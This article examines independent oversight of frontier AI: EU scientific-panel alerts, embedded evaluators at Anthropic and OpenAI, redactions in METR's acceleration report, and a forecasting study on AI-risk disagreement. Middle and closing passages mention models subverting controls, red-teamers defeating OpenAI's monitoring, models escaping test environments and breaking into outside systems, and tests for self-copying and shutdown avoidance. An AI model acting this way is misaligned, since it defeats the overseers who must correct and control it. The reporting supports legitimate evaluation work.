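Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk". The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

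Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, and the consequences of an alert are correspondingly small. The Commission may investigate after an alert, but the Act does not require it to. It can ask the developer for documents and, if necessary, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can require the developer to reduce a risk only if that testing produces a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

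This arrangement eases the evidence dilemma by requiring more evidence for more disruptive measures. Weak evidence can start an investigation without taking a product away from its users. But the panel cannot force an investigation, because the Commission can decline to open one. Article 90 also does not require anyone to publish an alert, so a lack of published alerts would not show that the panel had sent none.

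### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. The first arrangement was with the consulting company Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but was still working out the details.

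METR followed in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands. A Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

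Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits to the six evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic still generally tries to share design details when there is a strong enough reason. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

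METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic refused, outsiders might never learn of any criticism, as with the withdrawn paper that Polacheck described in the tuna dispute. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

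In October, METR was the only evaluator with employee-like access. According to Johnson, Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture this access by 30 November. Either SecureBio and Accenture gained it in the meantime, or Johnson's account simplifies the arrangement.

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | governments nominate the advisory panel | European Commission | Anthropic invites METR |
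| What they can see | mainly published evidence | also data the Commission obtains for them | most internal information about risk |
| What happens to their findings | published | sent to the AI Office | published, with some removals |
| Who must act on them | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison works for access, since a bank also knows more about its risks than outsiders do. But bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The published terms don't let METR stop a release, so it can influence a release only by persuading Anthropic or by alarming people who have power over the company.

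### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings.

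An evaluator can charge a fee for the evaluation and still meet those conditions. Whether Accenture meets them depends on its other dealings with Anthropic, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. A large contract can also influence a firm even if it isn't paid for favourable findings, because the firm may want the contract renewed.

METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It uses its own money and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives, although it has accepted free use of their models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. Few groups have the necessary expertise, so the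 same people may judge several competitors.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms vary considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developers | needs approval to discuss matters of substance with most staff |
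| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will still have considerable access to OpenAI. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside the company for four months. They will test whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Under the publication terms quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove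 confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but no surviving record shows it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's claim.

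Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access and will report any refusal by OpenAI. OpenAI is paying for computing but not for Transluce's work.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps the systems that most worry OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff out of the published findings. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. That committee might act on a finding the public never sees, and outsiders would then have to trust the committee much as they now have to trust the company.

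In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees' casual remarks can reveal a problem an evaluator would not think to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

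Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI's terms clearly fall short of what Altman promised, but the work can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A narrow investigation can reveal a flaw, but it is much weaker evidence that there are no others.

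Outside experts need time as well as access. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

METR has already published one investigation based on deep access to Anthropic. The investigation predates the embedded programme and is separate from it, but it shows what a company's right to remove information can do. Over 11 weeks, METR researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

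They reported in November that the company's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the analysis, but METR still published an overall conclusion.

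Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace caused by AI. The published figures don't settle whether it had. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, then at 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times (1 + 0.6 × 0.9), well short of a doubling. At the top of the interval, the same share gives about 2.1 times, which would cross the threshold.

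More detail might narrow that range, but Anthropic removed much of it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the company had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too.

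That is a reasonable argument against publishing the full report, but a weaker one against showing it to a second group of evaluators bound to secrecy, who could say whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

Experts may disagree even when they have the same evidence. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion alone could bring them to agree. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

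The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds.

| | Median before | Median after |
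|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The remaining gap is large enough to affect almost any decision. If these figures were the chance that a particular release would be disastrous, someone at 20% would withhold the system if a disaster were more than 4 times as bad as withholding a safe one, while someone at 0.12% would do so only if it were more than about 830 times as bad. Before the discussion, these thresholds were 3 and 999. Eight weeks of work therefore barely reduced the range of cases in which the two groups would make opposite choices.

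The disagreement went beyond misunderstanding. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, and their forecasts were much closer over a longer period and a wider set of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed more about how quickly a disaster could happen and which side had the burden of proof. Many sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting a claim as unusual as extinction by 2100, while the concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise.

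### A test result that might change minds

The institute asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

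An invented example shows why such a relevant result might do so little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose that if METR found these abilities, a concerned forecaster would move from 20% to 26% and a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.3%. If it did not, they would move to 17% and 0.1%. Both would be responding sensibly to the evidence, but a positive finding would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 26, even though it multiplied the sceptic's estimate by two and a half. A negative finding would narrow the gap to about 17.

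METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 includes no finding that a model has all three abilities. In 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some broke into outside systems. These incidents are relevant to part of the question, but they don't show that a model can survive independently while people try to shut it down. The forecasters chose METR as a judge before anyone knew how prominent it would become. A sceptic who shares Sacks's doubts about METR's independence might now reject a positive finding.

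METR's report on Anthropic's pace did change minds on a narrower question, leading many people to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz, who writes that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. But these were mostly people who already took the risk seriously, and Mowshowitz does not give the kind of before-and-after estimates from sceptics that the institute collected in 2023.
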